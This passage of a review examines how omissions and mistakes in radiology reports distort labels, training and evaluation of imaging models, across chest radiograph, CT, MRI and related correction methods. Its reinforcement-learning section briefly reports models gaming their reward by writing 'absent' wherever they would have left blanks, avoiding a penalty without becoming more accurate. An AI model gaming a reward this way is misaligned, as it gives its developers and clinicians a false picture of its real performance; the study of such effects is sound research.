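Many of the additions probably don't correct mistakes, because trainees working overnight often check quickly for anything urgent and leave the full description to the attending. The radiologist disagreed with eight of the attending's edits and only partly agreed with 27, so roughly one in seven changes to the final report was at least questionable.

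Sun and colleagues left out every edit that referred to an earlier examination, because nobody can check such a statement against a single scan. That was sensible for a benchmark, but the counts therefore exclude all edits that depend on comparison.

Some mistakes in reports do not come from misreading the image. *RadCoT*, which tests a way of finding errors in report text, includes a size recorded in metres instead of millimetres, a uterus described in a male patient, and an impression of possible ischemic changes (damage from poor blood supply) after findings that described the brain as normal. Brady attributes some report errors to dictation software. A labeler will usually pass such errors into the dataset.

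### True of the patient, but not visible on the film

In the Stanford test set, 49 impressions reported edema that the panel didn't see. The panel and the impressions agreed that edema was present in at most 52 cases, so the panel didn't see about half of the reported edema. It also didn't see at least 65 of the 158 reported effusions, or 41%. The physicians who wrote the impressions had earlier films for comparison, which the panel did not.

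Two readers can reasonably give different answers for the same film if only one knows the patient's history. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a faint haze appears on the radiographs of 60% of patients with mild edema and 20% of patients without it. A reader who knows nothing about the patients might expect 10 in 100 to have edema. Six of those 10 will show the haze, as will 18 of the other 90, so the chance of edema given a hazy film is 6 in 24, or 25%, and the sensible answer is "absent". Now take 100 patients who had obvious edema yesterday, 70 of whom still have some. The haze appears in 42 of the 70 and 6 of the other 30, so the chance of edema given a hazy film is 42 in 48, or 88%, and the sensible answer is "present, decreased".

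Knowing the patient's history doesn't always help this much. Brady cites a study in which five experienced radiologists read the same plain radiographs twice, five months apart, and had the clinical information only the second time. Their average accuracy rose from 77% to 80%. Earlier films may help more than a line of history, particularly for questions about change, but the study didn't test them.

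Context can also mislead radiologists. Jain and colleagues point to framing bias, in which the way the history is presented pushes the radiologist towards one diagnosis. Their reviewer also noted that radiologists had carried some diagnoses forward from earlier studies. "Decreased edema" might reflect a careful comparison of two films, or it might repeat the earlier diagnosis in milder terms. The label is the same either way, and finding out which happened would require evidence from outside both the film and the report, such as a CT scan from the same day.

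### Reports that begin as AI drafts

The reports in MIMIC-CXR date from 2011 to 2016 and those in CheXpert from 2002 to 2017, before software could write a usable report. Reports that hospitals collect from now on may be partly written by software, because companies are building systems that draft the whole report for a radiologist to edit and sign.

The most recent figures come from a vendor, Aidoc, which released a preliminary study of its investigational drafting system, First Read, on November 30, 2026. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), subspecialist radiologists rated reports on more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases without knowing which had started as AI drafts. They found discrepancies likely to be clinically important in 2.4% of CT reports written with a draft and 4.4% of those written without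 one. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%.

If independent studies confirm this, drafts will make archived reports somewhat more accurate. But the reviewers were rating existing reports, and second readers who can see a report find far fewer faults than those who can't. This should affect both groups, so the comparison may still hold, but the absolute rates are probably too low. The study also counted only clinically important discrepancies, and reviewers would not flag most of the differences between reports and images.

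Based on recent benchmarks, Jeong and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that report-writing models were not yet reliable or accurate enough for real-world use. Aidoc's result is compatible with this because those benchmarks score a model's text alone, while Aidoc tested radiologists who could correct the text.

Draft text that the radiologist leaves unchanged is a bigger worry for datasets. Suppose the drafting model tends not to mention enlarged hearts, and the radiologist, who has no clinical reason to mention one, signs the draft as it stands. A labeler later reads the report and marks the heart as normal. A new model trained on such labels learns to miss enlarged hearts too, and a test set made from such reports counts those misses as correct. Omissions differ at least partly from one radiologist to another, but a system used in hundreds of hospitals would leave out the same things everywhere.

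No one knows yet how large this effect will be. Hospitals could measure it if they kept each draft and compared it with the signed report, as Sun and colleagues did with the trainees' versions. If they keep only the signed report, a later dataset builder won't be able to tell which sentences the radiologist wrote and which were left in from the draft.

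## What does a model learn from flawed reports, and can training correct for them?

Errors in reports enter a model's training labels and text, and systematic errors do far more harm than random ones. Random errors mostly cancel out because, across many similar images, correct labels outnumber wrong ones. But the model learns errors that follow a pattern, so if reports regularly omit a finding, the model tends to omit it too.

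### When omissions distort a model

Suppose radiologists mention 70% of enlarged hearts, and whether they mention one doesn't depend on how the image looks. If a developer labels every report that doesn't mention an enlarged heart as negative, a classifier trained on those labels learns the probability that a report mentions an enlarged heart, which is 0.7 times the probability that the heart is enlarged. An image that should score 0.9 scores 0.63. All scores shrink by the same factor, so the ranking of the images and the AUC stay the same, and the developer can recover the lost positives by lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35.

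Suppose radiologists mention 90% of severely enlarged hearts but only 20% of mildly enlarged ones. A model that learns these rates gives a score of 0.2 to an image that clearly shows a mildly enlarged heart. It gives 0.45 to a blurred image that is equally likely to show a severely enlarged heart or a normal one. The blurred image ranks higher even though it is less likely to show an enlarged heart, and changing the threshold can't correct that order.

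Models that write reports can omit findings more often than the radiologists whose reports they were trained on, because they usually write whichever text is most probable. If radiologists mention an obviously enlarged heart in 45% of cases, the most probable report doesn't mention it, and the model may leave it out every time, raising the omission rate from 55% to 100%.

### Evidence that models tolerate some errors

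In *Development of image-based decision support systems*, Nowak, Schneider and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on about 88,000 chest radiographs of intensive-care patients at University Hospital Bonn. Research assistants labelled some of the reports by hand, and a text classifier trained on those labels labelled the rest. An image model trained only on the roughly 12,900 hand-labelled images had an average AUC of 0.745 across five findings. Training first on about 57,000 automatically labelled images, then on the hand-labelled ones, raised the average to 0.809, so the benefit of the extra images outweighed the harm from errors in the automatic labels.

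The same models seem to have learned to detect lung congestion (fluid backing up in the lungs) in some cases where the report left it out, as Nowak and colleagues conclude. The best model had an AUC of 0.745 for congestion on 2,099 test images labelled from reports, but 0.839 on 187 test images that a radiology resident reread. The published percentages imply that the resident saw congestion on 103 of the 187 images and that the reports had missed it on 11 of those.

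That is probably right, but it explains only part of the gap. The model flagged 24% of the images whose reports recorded no congestion and 12% of those on which the resident saw none. In the resident's sample, about 12% of the images without reported congestion showed it. If the model flags 60% of these, as it did for images with visible congestion, correcting their labels lowers the 24% to about 19% and closes roughly 40% of the gap. The rest may come from the choice of images, since reports mention congestion for half of the 187 images but only a third of the hand-labelled training images.

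Even random errors harm a model when there are enough of them. *Automated Labeling of German Chest X-Ray Radiology Reports using Deep Learning* (2023) compared pneumothorax classifiers trained on labels from different sources. Labels from a trained text classifier gave an AUC of 0.939 and manual labels 0.934, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Labels from a rule-based program gave 0.858. The rules were bad at recognising denials (F1 of 0.51, against 0.89 for the trained classifier), and radiologists deny a pneumothorax much more often than they report one. *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* (2021) also found that better labelers led to better image models on CheXpert.

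All of these studies trained classifiers. Rafferty and Rajan warn that such networks can also learn mistakes specific to one dataset, and will then look accurate when the test labels contain the same mistakes.

### What happens when a model learns to write like a radiologist

Kobayashi and colleagues further trained (fine-tuned) three existing vision-language models to reproduce the reports in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They then measured how often the models' reports mentioned effusion, atelectasis or an enlarged heart when the radiologist's report did. They also computed ROUGE-L, which scores from 0 to 1 how much wording two texts share in the same order.

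| Model | Dataset | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | ROUGE-L before | ROUGE-L after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | CheXpert | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| LLaVA-Rad | MIMIC-CXR | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| MedGemma | CheXpert | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| MedGemma | MIMIC-CXR | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| NV-Reason | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| NV-Reason | MIMIC-CXR | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

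After fine-tuning, every model produced text more similar to the radiologists' reports but detected fewer of these three findings. A developer who measured only text similarity would have recorded an improvement in all six cases.

The team blames the omissions in the training reports. The results fit that explanation, since the models missed findings that radiologists had mentioned, as one would expect if leaving findings out had become the most probable output. But fine-tuning also changes the style and length of the reports, and a shorter report has less room for findings. Fine-tuning did not make the models worse at everything, since F1 over all 14 observations on CheXpert rose for LLaVA-Rad and MedGemma.

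### Comparisons with scans the model never saw

Models also learn from reports to make claims their input cannot support, such as "unchanged" or "stable compared to previous study". According to *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025), models trained without the earlier scans invent comparisons even for patients who have never been scanned before.

*Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) measured how often a model invents references to earlier reports. An automated search for typical phrases found such references in 43.0% of the reports the model generated. The researchers then deleted every sentence with such a reference from the training reports and trained the model again. The invented references fell by 99.8%, but F1 for the findings fell by 4.0%. F1 probably fell because a sentence such as "small left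 effusion, unchanged" contains a finding as well as a comparison, so deleting it leaves the effusion out of the training report.

*Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, 2022) used GPT-3 to rewrite reports without references to earlier exams, and also tested a classifier that deletes only the words that make those references. A report-writing system retrained on the edited reports scored 2.57 points higher on a measure of text similarity.

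However, rewriting cannot fix every error. "Decreased edema" becomes "edema", but this may still describe something not visible on the film, since the Stanford panel could not see about half of the edema that the reports mentioned.

A third approach is to train the model to prefer reports that don't mention earlier scans. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) tested models trained this way on two versions of the same 1,383 MIMIC-CXR reports, the originals and copies from which GPT-4 had removed mentions of earlier scans. The researchers expected a model that often invents comparisons to match the originals better, and an otherwise identical model that rarely does so to match the edited copies better. A benchmark that uses the original reports can therefore reward a model for inventing comparisons.

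### Correction 1: an image model teaches a text model

Jain and colleagues tried to correct the labels before a model is trained on them. Their labeler, VisualCheXbert, reads a report and predicts what radiologists would see on the image. Having radiologists read hundreds of thousands of images to train the labeler would have cost too much, so they trained it on an image classifier's predictions instead.

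1. They trained the image classifier on CheXpert, using the labels that the rule-based program had extracted from reports.
2. They ran it on the images in MIMIC-CXR, which it had never seen, and recorded its probability for each of the 14 observations.
3. They trained a text model of the BERT type to predict these probabilities from the impression of the report alone.
4. They fitted a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) that combines the text model's 14 outputs into a yes or no for each finding. Here they used the image-read labels of the 500 Stanford test studies, always fitting on 499 and predicting the one left out.

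A classifier trained on flawed labels can improve them to the extent that the omissions are random. It trains on many enlarged hearts, some mentioned in their reports and some not, so it gives a raised probability to any heart that looks like them, even when the report for that image omits the finding.

The next table gives F1 scores measured against the readings of the panel that looked at the images. "Rules" means the CheXpert labeler's labels, with all "uncertain" labels counted as present or all counted as absent, whichever scored better. "Rules with regression" applies step 4 directly to those labels, without an image model.

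| Finding | Rules | Rules with regression | VisualCheXbert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Edema | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Lung opacity | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Support devices | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| No finding | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

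VisualCheXbert also beat the radiologist who labelled the impressions, by 0.12 or 0.21 on average, depending on how one counts the radiologist's "uncertain" labels. It did worse than the radiologist only on pleural effusion, by 0.06 on the more favourable count.

Of the average gain of 0.14 over the rules, 0.11 comes from the regression, which learned from labels read from images, and only 0.03 comes from the image classifier. Almost half of the total gain comes from a single finding, enlarged cardiomediastinum. The panel saw it on 253 of the 500 studies, so a program that always answered "present" would score 0.67, the same as the rules with regression.

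A text model can outscore a radiologist at this task because it predicts findings that the report leaves out. In a separate regression on the radiologist's labels, Jain and colleagues found that a report of edema roughly doubled the odds of an enlarged cardiomediastinum on the image, which makes sense because heart failure causes both. They also found that a report of atelectasis multiplied the odds of a support device by 0.28. They attribute this to intensive care, where most patients have devices and radiologists seldom mention atelectasis. A labeler that learns such patterns is learning Stanford's reporting habits, so its labels could be wrong at a hospital with different habits.

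### Correction 2: treat silence as unknown

Kobayashi and colleagues change the training loss and leave the reports as they are. Their method, PU-DPO, combines two older ideas. Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning uses data in which some examples are known positives and the rest could be positive or negative. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of texts, one of which it should prefer.

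To make a pair, the team has the model write a report, and then has a language model edit it into two versions. One mentions a particular finding, such as a small left pleural effusion, and the other leaves it out. The model's preference for the version with the finding is

p = σ(z), with z = β · [ log(π(with) / π₀(with)) − log(π(without) / π₀(without)) ]

where π(with) and π(without) are the probabilities that the model gives to the two versions, π₀ is the same probability before this training began, β is a constant that sets the scale, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If the finding is present, the loss is −log p, which is small when the model strongly prefers to mention it. If it is absent, the loss is −log(1 − p).

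Ordinary DPO takes the answer from the report, so a silent report counts as "absent" and pushes the model towards omission. PU-DPO uses this loss instead:

loss = α · A − α · B + C

- α is the share of all images that really show the finding, whether or not the report mentions it.
- A is the average of −log p over images whose reports mention the finding.
- B is the average of −log(1 − p) over those same images, which is the penalty they would incur if someone had wrongly labelled them "absent".
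- C is the average of −log(1 − p) over all images, as if the finding were absent everywhere.

C is wrong for every image that shows the finding, and these images make up a share α of the total. Subtracting α · B removes their contribution and leaves the loss for the images that truly lack the finding, even though nobody has identified those images.

Suppose 40 of 100 images show an effusion, but the reports mention only 30 of the 40. The model's preference p for mentioning an effusion is 0.8 on those 40 images and 0.1 on the other 60. With perfect labels, the average loss would be 0.4 × 0.22 + 0.6 × 0.11 = 0.15. Counting the ten omitted effusions as absent raises it to 0.29. Training can reduce this loss by lowering p on the images that show an effusion, because the loss on those images is smallest when p is 0.75, the share of effusions that the reports mention. PU-DPO's formula removes the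 penalty for preferring to mention the omitted effusions. If all 100 images were treated as having no effusion, the average loss would be 0.71, and the formula uses this to give 0.4 × 0.22 − 0.4 × 1.61 + 0.71 = 0.15, the same loss as with perfect labels.

The subtraction is valid only if the images whose reports mention a finding are a fair sample of all images that show it, meaning that whether a radiologist omits the finding does not depend on the image. Kobayashi and colleagues relax this assumption by allowing each subtype, such as mild cardiomegaly, its own omission rate. Within a subtype, omission must still be independent of the image.

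Omissions of enlarged hearts are probably related to how the image looks, because radiologists are especially likely to omit them in intensive care, where films look different from those taken elsewhere. In the 500 Stanford studies, the team compared images whose reports mentioned a finding with images whose reports omitted it. The two groups differed significantly for cardiomegaly (p = 0.016). The test found no significant difference for atelectasis or effusion, though only 20 omitted effusions were available.

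The team first tested the method under conditions that satisfy the assumption. They randomly deleted 10% to 30% of the positive mentions from CheXpert cases with clear labels, then trained MedGemma on those cases. Deleting 30% of the cardiomegaly mentions lowered sensitivity from 0.77 to 0.68 with ordinary DPO and from 0.80 to 0.78 with PU-DPO. For effusion, with 20% of mentions deleted, sensitivity was 0.69 with DPO and 0.76 with PU-DPO. DPO's sensitivity was higher, at 0.73, with 30% deleted, so the harm did not grow steadily.

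The gains were smaller on real reports. The table gives the combined F1 for effusion, atelectasis and cardiomegaly, scored on reports that clearly state whether the finding is present.

| Model | Dataset | Before | DPO | PU-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | CheXpert | 0.790 | 0.829 | 0.840 |
| LLaVA-Rad | MIMIC-CXR | 0.722 | 0.789 | 0.821 |
| MedGemma | CheXpert | 0.798 | 0.826 | 0.841 |
| MedGemma | MIMIC-CXR | 0.759 | 0.794 | 0.807 |
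| NV-Reason | CheXpert | 0.814 | 0.806 | 0.818 |
| NV-Reason | MIMIC-CXR | 0.729 | 0.738 | 0.752 |

PU-DPO scored higher than ordinary DPO in every comparison, by 0.011 to 0.032. For LLaVA-Rad and MedGemma, though, most of the improvement came from the preference training itself rather than the correction for unmentioned findings. LLaVA-Rad's gain also came with more false alarms, as its specificity on CheXpert fell from 0.89 to 0.82.

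These scores cannot measure whether a model finds what the reports left out, so the team used the 500 Stanford studies again to test this. The correction helped the models recover omitted cases of atelectasis, but it did no better than ordinary DPO for cardiomegaly, the finding that radiologists omit most often. The team adds that 500 studies are too few to be sure of the gains.

Another weakness of PU-DPO is that someone has to supply α, and estimates differ widely. The team's software estimated that 9% of CheXpert images whose reports don't mention mild cardiomegaly show it. Their two radiologists had found 7% for cardiomegaly of any degree. In the Stanford test set, the panel saw an enlarged heart on at least 22% of the images without a positive report. The choice matters because a higher α pushes the model to mention more findings. In the experiment with 20% of effusions deleted, the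 true α was 0.5. Setting it to 0.4 gave a sensitivity of 0.69, no better than ordinary DPO, while 0.6 gave 0.81.

PU-DPO also assumes that the findings a report mentions are really there, and it has no term for those that are not. For effusion, this is a larger problem than omissions. At Stanford, the impressions omitted 11 effusions but mentioned 65 that the panel did not see. When a radiologist checked a sample of the training pairs, 6 of the 20 texts based on a reported finding were wrong or doubtful, mostly because the original report had been too certain.

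### Correction 3: mix report labels with an image model's predictions

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) held a competition in 2026 to detect 12 abnormalities on knee MRI. It supplied 4,407 studies with reports, and two specialist radiologists and an adjudicator had set expert labels for 58 of them. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (Kooklan, 2026) uses those 58 studies to test which kind of training label is closest to the expert labels.

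Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, read all the reports and produced one set of labels. A public image model trained on those labels produced another, using a version for each study that had not trained on that study. The last set was a plain average of the two. The table gives the AUC of each set against the experts for some findings and the average over all 12.

| Finding | Report labels | Image model | Average of both |
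|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior cruciate ligament tear | 0.996 | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Medial collateral ligament tear | 0.992 | 0.846 | 0.975 |
| Arthritis behind the kneecap | 0.945 | 0.809 | 0.915 |
| Effusion (fluid in the joint) | 0.820 | 0.957 | 0.928 |
| Bone contusion (bruise) | 0.865 | 0.947 | 0.921 |
| Baker's cyst (fluid-filled swelling behind the knee) | 0.831 | 0.913 | 0.895 |
| Synovitis (inflamed joint lining) | 0.783 | 0.840 | 0.857 |
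| All 12 findings | 0.892 | 0.896 | 0.927 |

The report labels and the image model were about equally good overall, but they failed on different findings. Clinicians usually order a knee MRI because of a possible ligament or cartilage injury, and radiologists nearly always write whether a ligament is torn. They report fluid, bruises and inflammation less consistently, but the image model could detect these from the scan. Averaging the two scored 0.035 higher than the report labels alone (95% interval 0.019 to 0.052).

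Omissions from the reports explain only some of this. When Kooklan used the image model only for findings the report did not mention, the AUC fell slightly, to 0.886. Of the 35 knees in which the experts saw an effusion, the report explicitly denied it in 13 and didn't mention it in 4. The reporting radiologists probably required more fluid than the experts did before calling it an effusion. They overreported contusions, however, recording one in 15 of the 39 knees where the experts saw none. A method that treats unmentioned findings as unknown, such as PU-DPO, would not correct the false denials or the overreported contusions.

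Better labels did not produce a better model here. Kooklan trained the same type of image model twice, once on the report labels and once on the average. On the competition's hidden test set, the model trained on the report labels scored 0.877 and the one trained on the better labels scored 0.872. The difference is too small to show that report labels are superior, but there is no sign of the 0.035 gain.

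An earlier comparison that favoured the averaged labels was flawed. They led 0.876 to 0.857 on the 58 expert-labelled studies, each scored by a model that had not trained on it. But the two models ran on different versions of the code, and the public image model had used a different split of the data, so its predictions could carry information about the held-out studies into the training labels. In the one part of the data where the code matched, the two kinds of labels gave the same agreement with the reports, and the gap on the 11 expert-labelled studies there was small.

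Kooklan also found a correction that improved only the model's agreement with reports. For each type of scanner, he calculated how often the reports stated each finding, then shifted the model's scores towards that rate. Agreement with the reports rose by 0.003 in AUC, as much as with his best other adjustment, while agreement with the experts barely changed (−0.003 to +0.002). Scanner type indicates the hospital, and hospitals differ in how readily their radiologists write down a finding. A developer with only report labels to test against would have kept this change, even though it made the model better only at predicting what radiologists write, not at reading knee scans.

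The fifth-place team had a similar problem. When its training and test sets both included studies from one hospital, AUC against the reports rose by 0.019, but AUC against the experts did not.

Seven of the eight top-ten teams that published their methods dealt with the weakness of reports by giving a language model the training images as well. The second-placed team's labels reached an AUC of 0.899 against the 58 expert-labelled studies when made from reports alone, and 0.942 when made from reports and images. For effusion, the AUC rose from 0.806 to 0.975. That team scored 0.960 on the hidden test set, but its method differed from Kooklan's in many other ways, and no team measured how much the better labels contributed. All the teams had also tuned their labels on the same 58 studies, in which some findings have only 9 to 12 positive cases.

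### How silence distorts the gains from reinforcement learning

Developers increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each output and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scoring program also needs a rule for findings that a report doesn't mention. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of rule matters.

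The model takes a chest radiograph and fills in a checklist of 12 findings. A separate language model, the checker, receives the checklist and one sentence from a report, such as "No pleural effusion", but not the image. It then determines whether the checklist supports the sentence. The reward is 1 if the checker's answer matches the label extracted from the report, and 0 otherwise.

The team tested the checker on pairs of images whose labels differ only in the finding that the sentence describes, so it should accept the sentence for one image and reject it for the other. The score is the share of pairs with both verdicts right minus the share with both wrong. A checker that ignores the image gives the same verdict for both images in a pair, so it scores 0.

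The checklists covered an average of 10.4 of the 12 findings before training, and 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9 after three separate training runs. During training, the software entered every omitted finding as "absent", so leaving one blank carried no direct penalty. Two checkers then read the same finished checklists, once with the blanks and once with "absent" filled in. One had given the rewards during training, and the other, MedGemma, had played no part in it. The figures are gains from training, in percentage points, on 237 pairs.

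| Checker | Gain with blanks left in | Gain with blanks entered as "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| The checker used in training | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| MedGemma | 7.0 | 3.1 |

Filling in the blanks raised the measured gain for one checker and lowered it for the other. Either change alone could be due to chance, but the difference between them, 6.2 points (95% interval 2.0 to 10.5), probably isn't. The difference was 7.7 points in a repeat of the comparison on held-out patients. A researcher could therefore use the same checklists to report that training had nearly doubled the improvement or more than halved it, by changing only how the blanks look and who reads them.

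Checkers vary widely in how they treat a blank, meaning a finding the checklist doesn't mention. In one test, eight checkers accepted anywhere from 1% to 97% of the sentences that correctly denied such a finding. Entering the blanks as "absent" removed most of this disagreement. Seven of the eight then accepted at least 97% of the correct denials, but they also accepted about 90% or more of the denials that were wrong according to the label.

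Training improved the checklists on held-out patients by 11.8 points as judged by MedGemma, and by 12.6 points under a simple rule that compares the checklist entry with the sentence. But the team could not rule out that false alarms had risen by more than the limit it set in advance. Progress was also uneven, and in two of the three runs the model ended up marking an enlarged heart on every image.

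Vosoughi and colleagues then reduced the reward for each finding the model left out. The new models filled in all 12 findings every time, but they were no better at telling the paired images apart. A model can avoid the penalty by writing "absent" wherever it would have written nothing. The team suggests giving separate credit for correctly reporting a finding as present and for correctly reporting one as absent. The labels in this study came from a rule-based labeler reading the reports, so even separate credit would reward the model for agreeing with a radiologist's mistake.

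## Do CT, MRI and pathology reports have the same problems?

Radiologists also leave findings out of CT and MRI reports, and software makes mistakes when it turns those reports into labels, but the proportions differ from those for chest radiographs. At one London hospital, head MRI reports were almost always right about whether a scan was abnormal. In pathology, one report covers many slides and a model often sees only one of them, a problem that barely arises with chest radiographs. For CT, nearly all the checks compare labels with the text of reports, so there is little evidence on what the reports omit.

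### Chest CT

*Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* used GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 CT-RATE reports for the dataset's 18 findings, with instructions to count doubtful findings as present and unmentioned ones as absent. The old and new labels agreed for 96.4% of about 440,000 report-finding pairs, with a kappa of 0.884.

Agreement was highest for hiatal hernia (part of the stomach pushing up into the chest), at 99.6%, and lowest for lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), at 79.4%. Lymphadenopathy accounted for about 5,000 disagreements, roughly a third of the dataset's total. A radiology fellow and a board-certified radiologist then read the reports for 200 sampled disagreements and decided which label fitted the text.

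| Disagreements reviewed | GPT-5.4's label fitted | Original label fitted | Both fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on lymphadenopathy | 91 | 8 | 1 |
| 100 on the other findings | 72 | 25 | 3 |

If those verdicts are typical, the original lymphadenopathy label is wrong for about 4,600 reports, or nearly one in five. The estimate is rough because the team sampled equal numbers of disagreements in each direction, but a separate check also suggests that many of the labels are wrong. *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions* (Durugöl, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used another language model to extract findings from the CT-RATE reports. The official label is positive for lymphadenopathy in 25% of scans, while the model extracted that finding for 6%.

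Many of the disputed reports mention only small lymph nodes, which any healthy person has. Durugöl and colleagues used a language model to extract findings from 500 sentences. A physician checked the findings and judged 4.1% of them wrong, and half of the errors involved lymph nodes. For example, the model had turned "no lymph node of pathological size" into "lymph node: absent".

The original labels are good on average. Against 100 random reports that the Tokyo radiologists labelled in full, they had an F1 of 0.938, compared with 0.951 for GPT-5.4 and 0.960 for a majority vote of three language models. These scores are averages over 18 findings, so they can easily hide poor labels for one finding.

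A model trained on such labels can also learn patterns specific to one dataset. Durugöl and colleagues trained the same small image model twice, once on CT-RATE's labels and once on the findings they had extracted. They tested both versions on CT-RATE and on RAD-ChestCT, a collection from another hospital with labels taken from that hospital's reports. The table gives the AUC.

| Finding | CT-RATE, official labels | CT-RATE, extracted findings | RAD-ChestCT, official labels | RAD-ChestCT, extracted findings |
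|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.985 | 0.981 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| Lymphadenopathy | 0.796 | 0.766 | 0.786 | 0.805 |
| Fibrotic sequela (scarring) | 0.762 | 0.742 | 0.619 | 0.831 |

For lymphadenopathy and scarring, the official labels gave the better score at the original hospital but the worse one at the other hospital. The differences for lymphadenopathy are small. The gap for scarring at the second hospital is very large, and Durugöl and colleagues attribute it to the two datasets labelling scarring differently.

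A label that matches the report text almost perfectly may differ from what radiologists elsewhere would report. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *GreenRFM*, had Chinese radiologists review the images of 554 CT-RATE scans labelled positive for hiatal hernia. Following local practice, they would have reported a hernia in only 188 (34%). The other 366 labels may still be correct, because radiologists probably differ on how large a hernia must be before they report it.

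This threshold explains only part of the difference between hospitals. About 14% of CT-RATE scans have a positive hiatal hernia label, against 0.35% of 29,377 chest CT scans at Anhui Provincial Hospital in China. The stricter threshold would lower the CT-RATE figure to about 5%. The remaining gap may come partly from differences between the patients and partly from hernias that the reports leave out, because 92% of the Anhui reports either don't mention a hiatal hernia or are unclear about it.

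### Abdominal CT

Merlin is a public collection of about 25,500 abdominal CT scans with reports. Its official labels mark each of 30 findings as present, absent or not mentioned. Li and colleagues had Doubao, a language model from ByteDance, label the same reports, using one value for both "uncertain" and "not mentioned".

Where both sets of labels gave a definite answer, they matched almost perfectly (F1 of 0.96). Counting every uncertain or unmentioned finding as absent lowered F1 to 0.46. Recall was still 0.97, but precision was 0.33, so for every finding that both sets marked as present, Doubao marked roughly two more that the official labels did not. Most of these extra findings were probably left blank in the official labels, since the two sets rarely contradicted each other.

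The same choice made much less difference to a trained image model. Its AUC was 0.858 when training skipped the uncertain and unmentioned findings and 0.844 when it counted them as absent. In a separate test, counting them all as absent lowered the AUC from 0.856 to 0.828, and counting them all as present lowered it to 0.785. Findings that these reports don't mention are evidently absent more often than present. But the test labels also came from reports, so these scores don't measure omissions.

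How unmentioned findings are handled also affects test scores. Durugöl and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.923 on Merlin when they skipped unmentioned findings and 0.889 when they counted them as absent. Some of the apparent false positives behind the lower score may be real findings that the radiologist saw no need to mention.

To check Doubao's labels, a board-certified radiologist read excerpts from the reports behind 565 of them.

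| Radiologist's reading of the report | Doubao: present | Doubao: absent | Doubao: uncertain or unmentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present (340) | 233 | 25 | 82 |
| Absent (171) | 3 | 132 | 36 |
| Uncertain (54) | 4 | 11 | 39 |

Only three of Doubao's 240 positive labels were for findings the radiologist judged absent, but Doubao missed many findings that were present. Li and colleagues report a sensitivity of 90.3%, which excludes 82 present findings that Doubao marked as uncertain or unmentioned. With those included, Doubao found 233 of 340, or 69%. In some of the missed cases, the radiologist had written "renal cyst" and Doubao did not apply the broader label for dark areas in the kidney.

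Li and colleagues call these errors conservative. They do little harm if training skips the uncertain and unmentioned labels, but converting those labels to "absent" would turn 107 of the 340 present findings, nearly a third, into false negatives.

A newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with the radiologist on 91.7% of the labels when given six additional rules in its prompt, compared with 71.5% for Doubao. The 91.7% figure is probably somewhat inflated, because the team derived the rules from Doubao's mistakes on the same 565 labels.

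The audit also provides little evidence about omissions. The team included only reports that had a sentence with a keyword for the finding, which excluded reports that didn't mention it, and the radiologist did not look at the scans.

### Head MRI

*Labelling imaging datasets on the basis of neuroradiology reports* (Wood, Kafiabadi and colleagues, 2020) compared head MRI reports directly with the images, using scans from King's College Hospital in London. Neuroradiologists labelled the reports by hand, then labelled the images of 500 examinations using the same rules. For 250 of these, they recorded only whether the scan was normal or abnormal, and the report labels had a sensitivity of 98.7% and a specificity of 96.6% against the image labels. For the other 250, they recorded twelve categories.

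| Category | Sensitivity of report labels | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign body | 100% | 99.6% |
| Shrinkage of the upper brain | 100% | 94.6% |
| Mass, such as a tumour | 97.9% | 93.6% |
| White matter inflammation | 95.6% | 100% |
| Acute stroke | 94.4% | 99.5% |
| Small vessel disease | 90.5% | 95.6% |
| Vascular abnormality, such as an aneurysm | 83.3% | 88.4% |
| Damage, such as an old injury | 82.4% | 92.7% |
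| Shrinkage of the cerebellum and brainstem | 77.7% | 94.3% |
| Hydrocephalus (excess fluid in the brain's cavities) | 70.0% | 99.6% |
| Haemorrhage | 69.2% | 99.6% |
| Abnormality outside the skull | 60.0% | 94.7% |

The lowest sensitivities are based on few cases. The published figures are consistent with 9 of 13 haemorrhages, 7 of 10 cases of hydrocephalus and 12 of 20 abnormalities outside the skull. With 13 cases, the true sensitivity for haemorrhage could be anywhere from about 42% to 87%.

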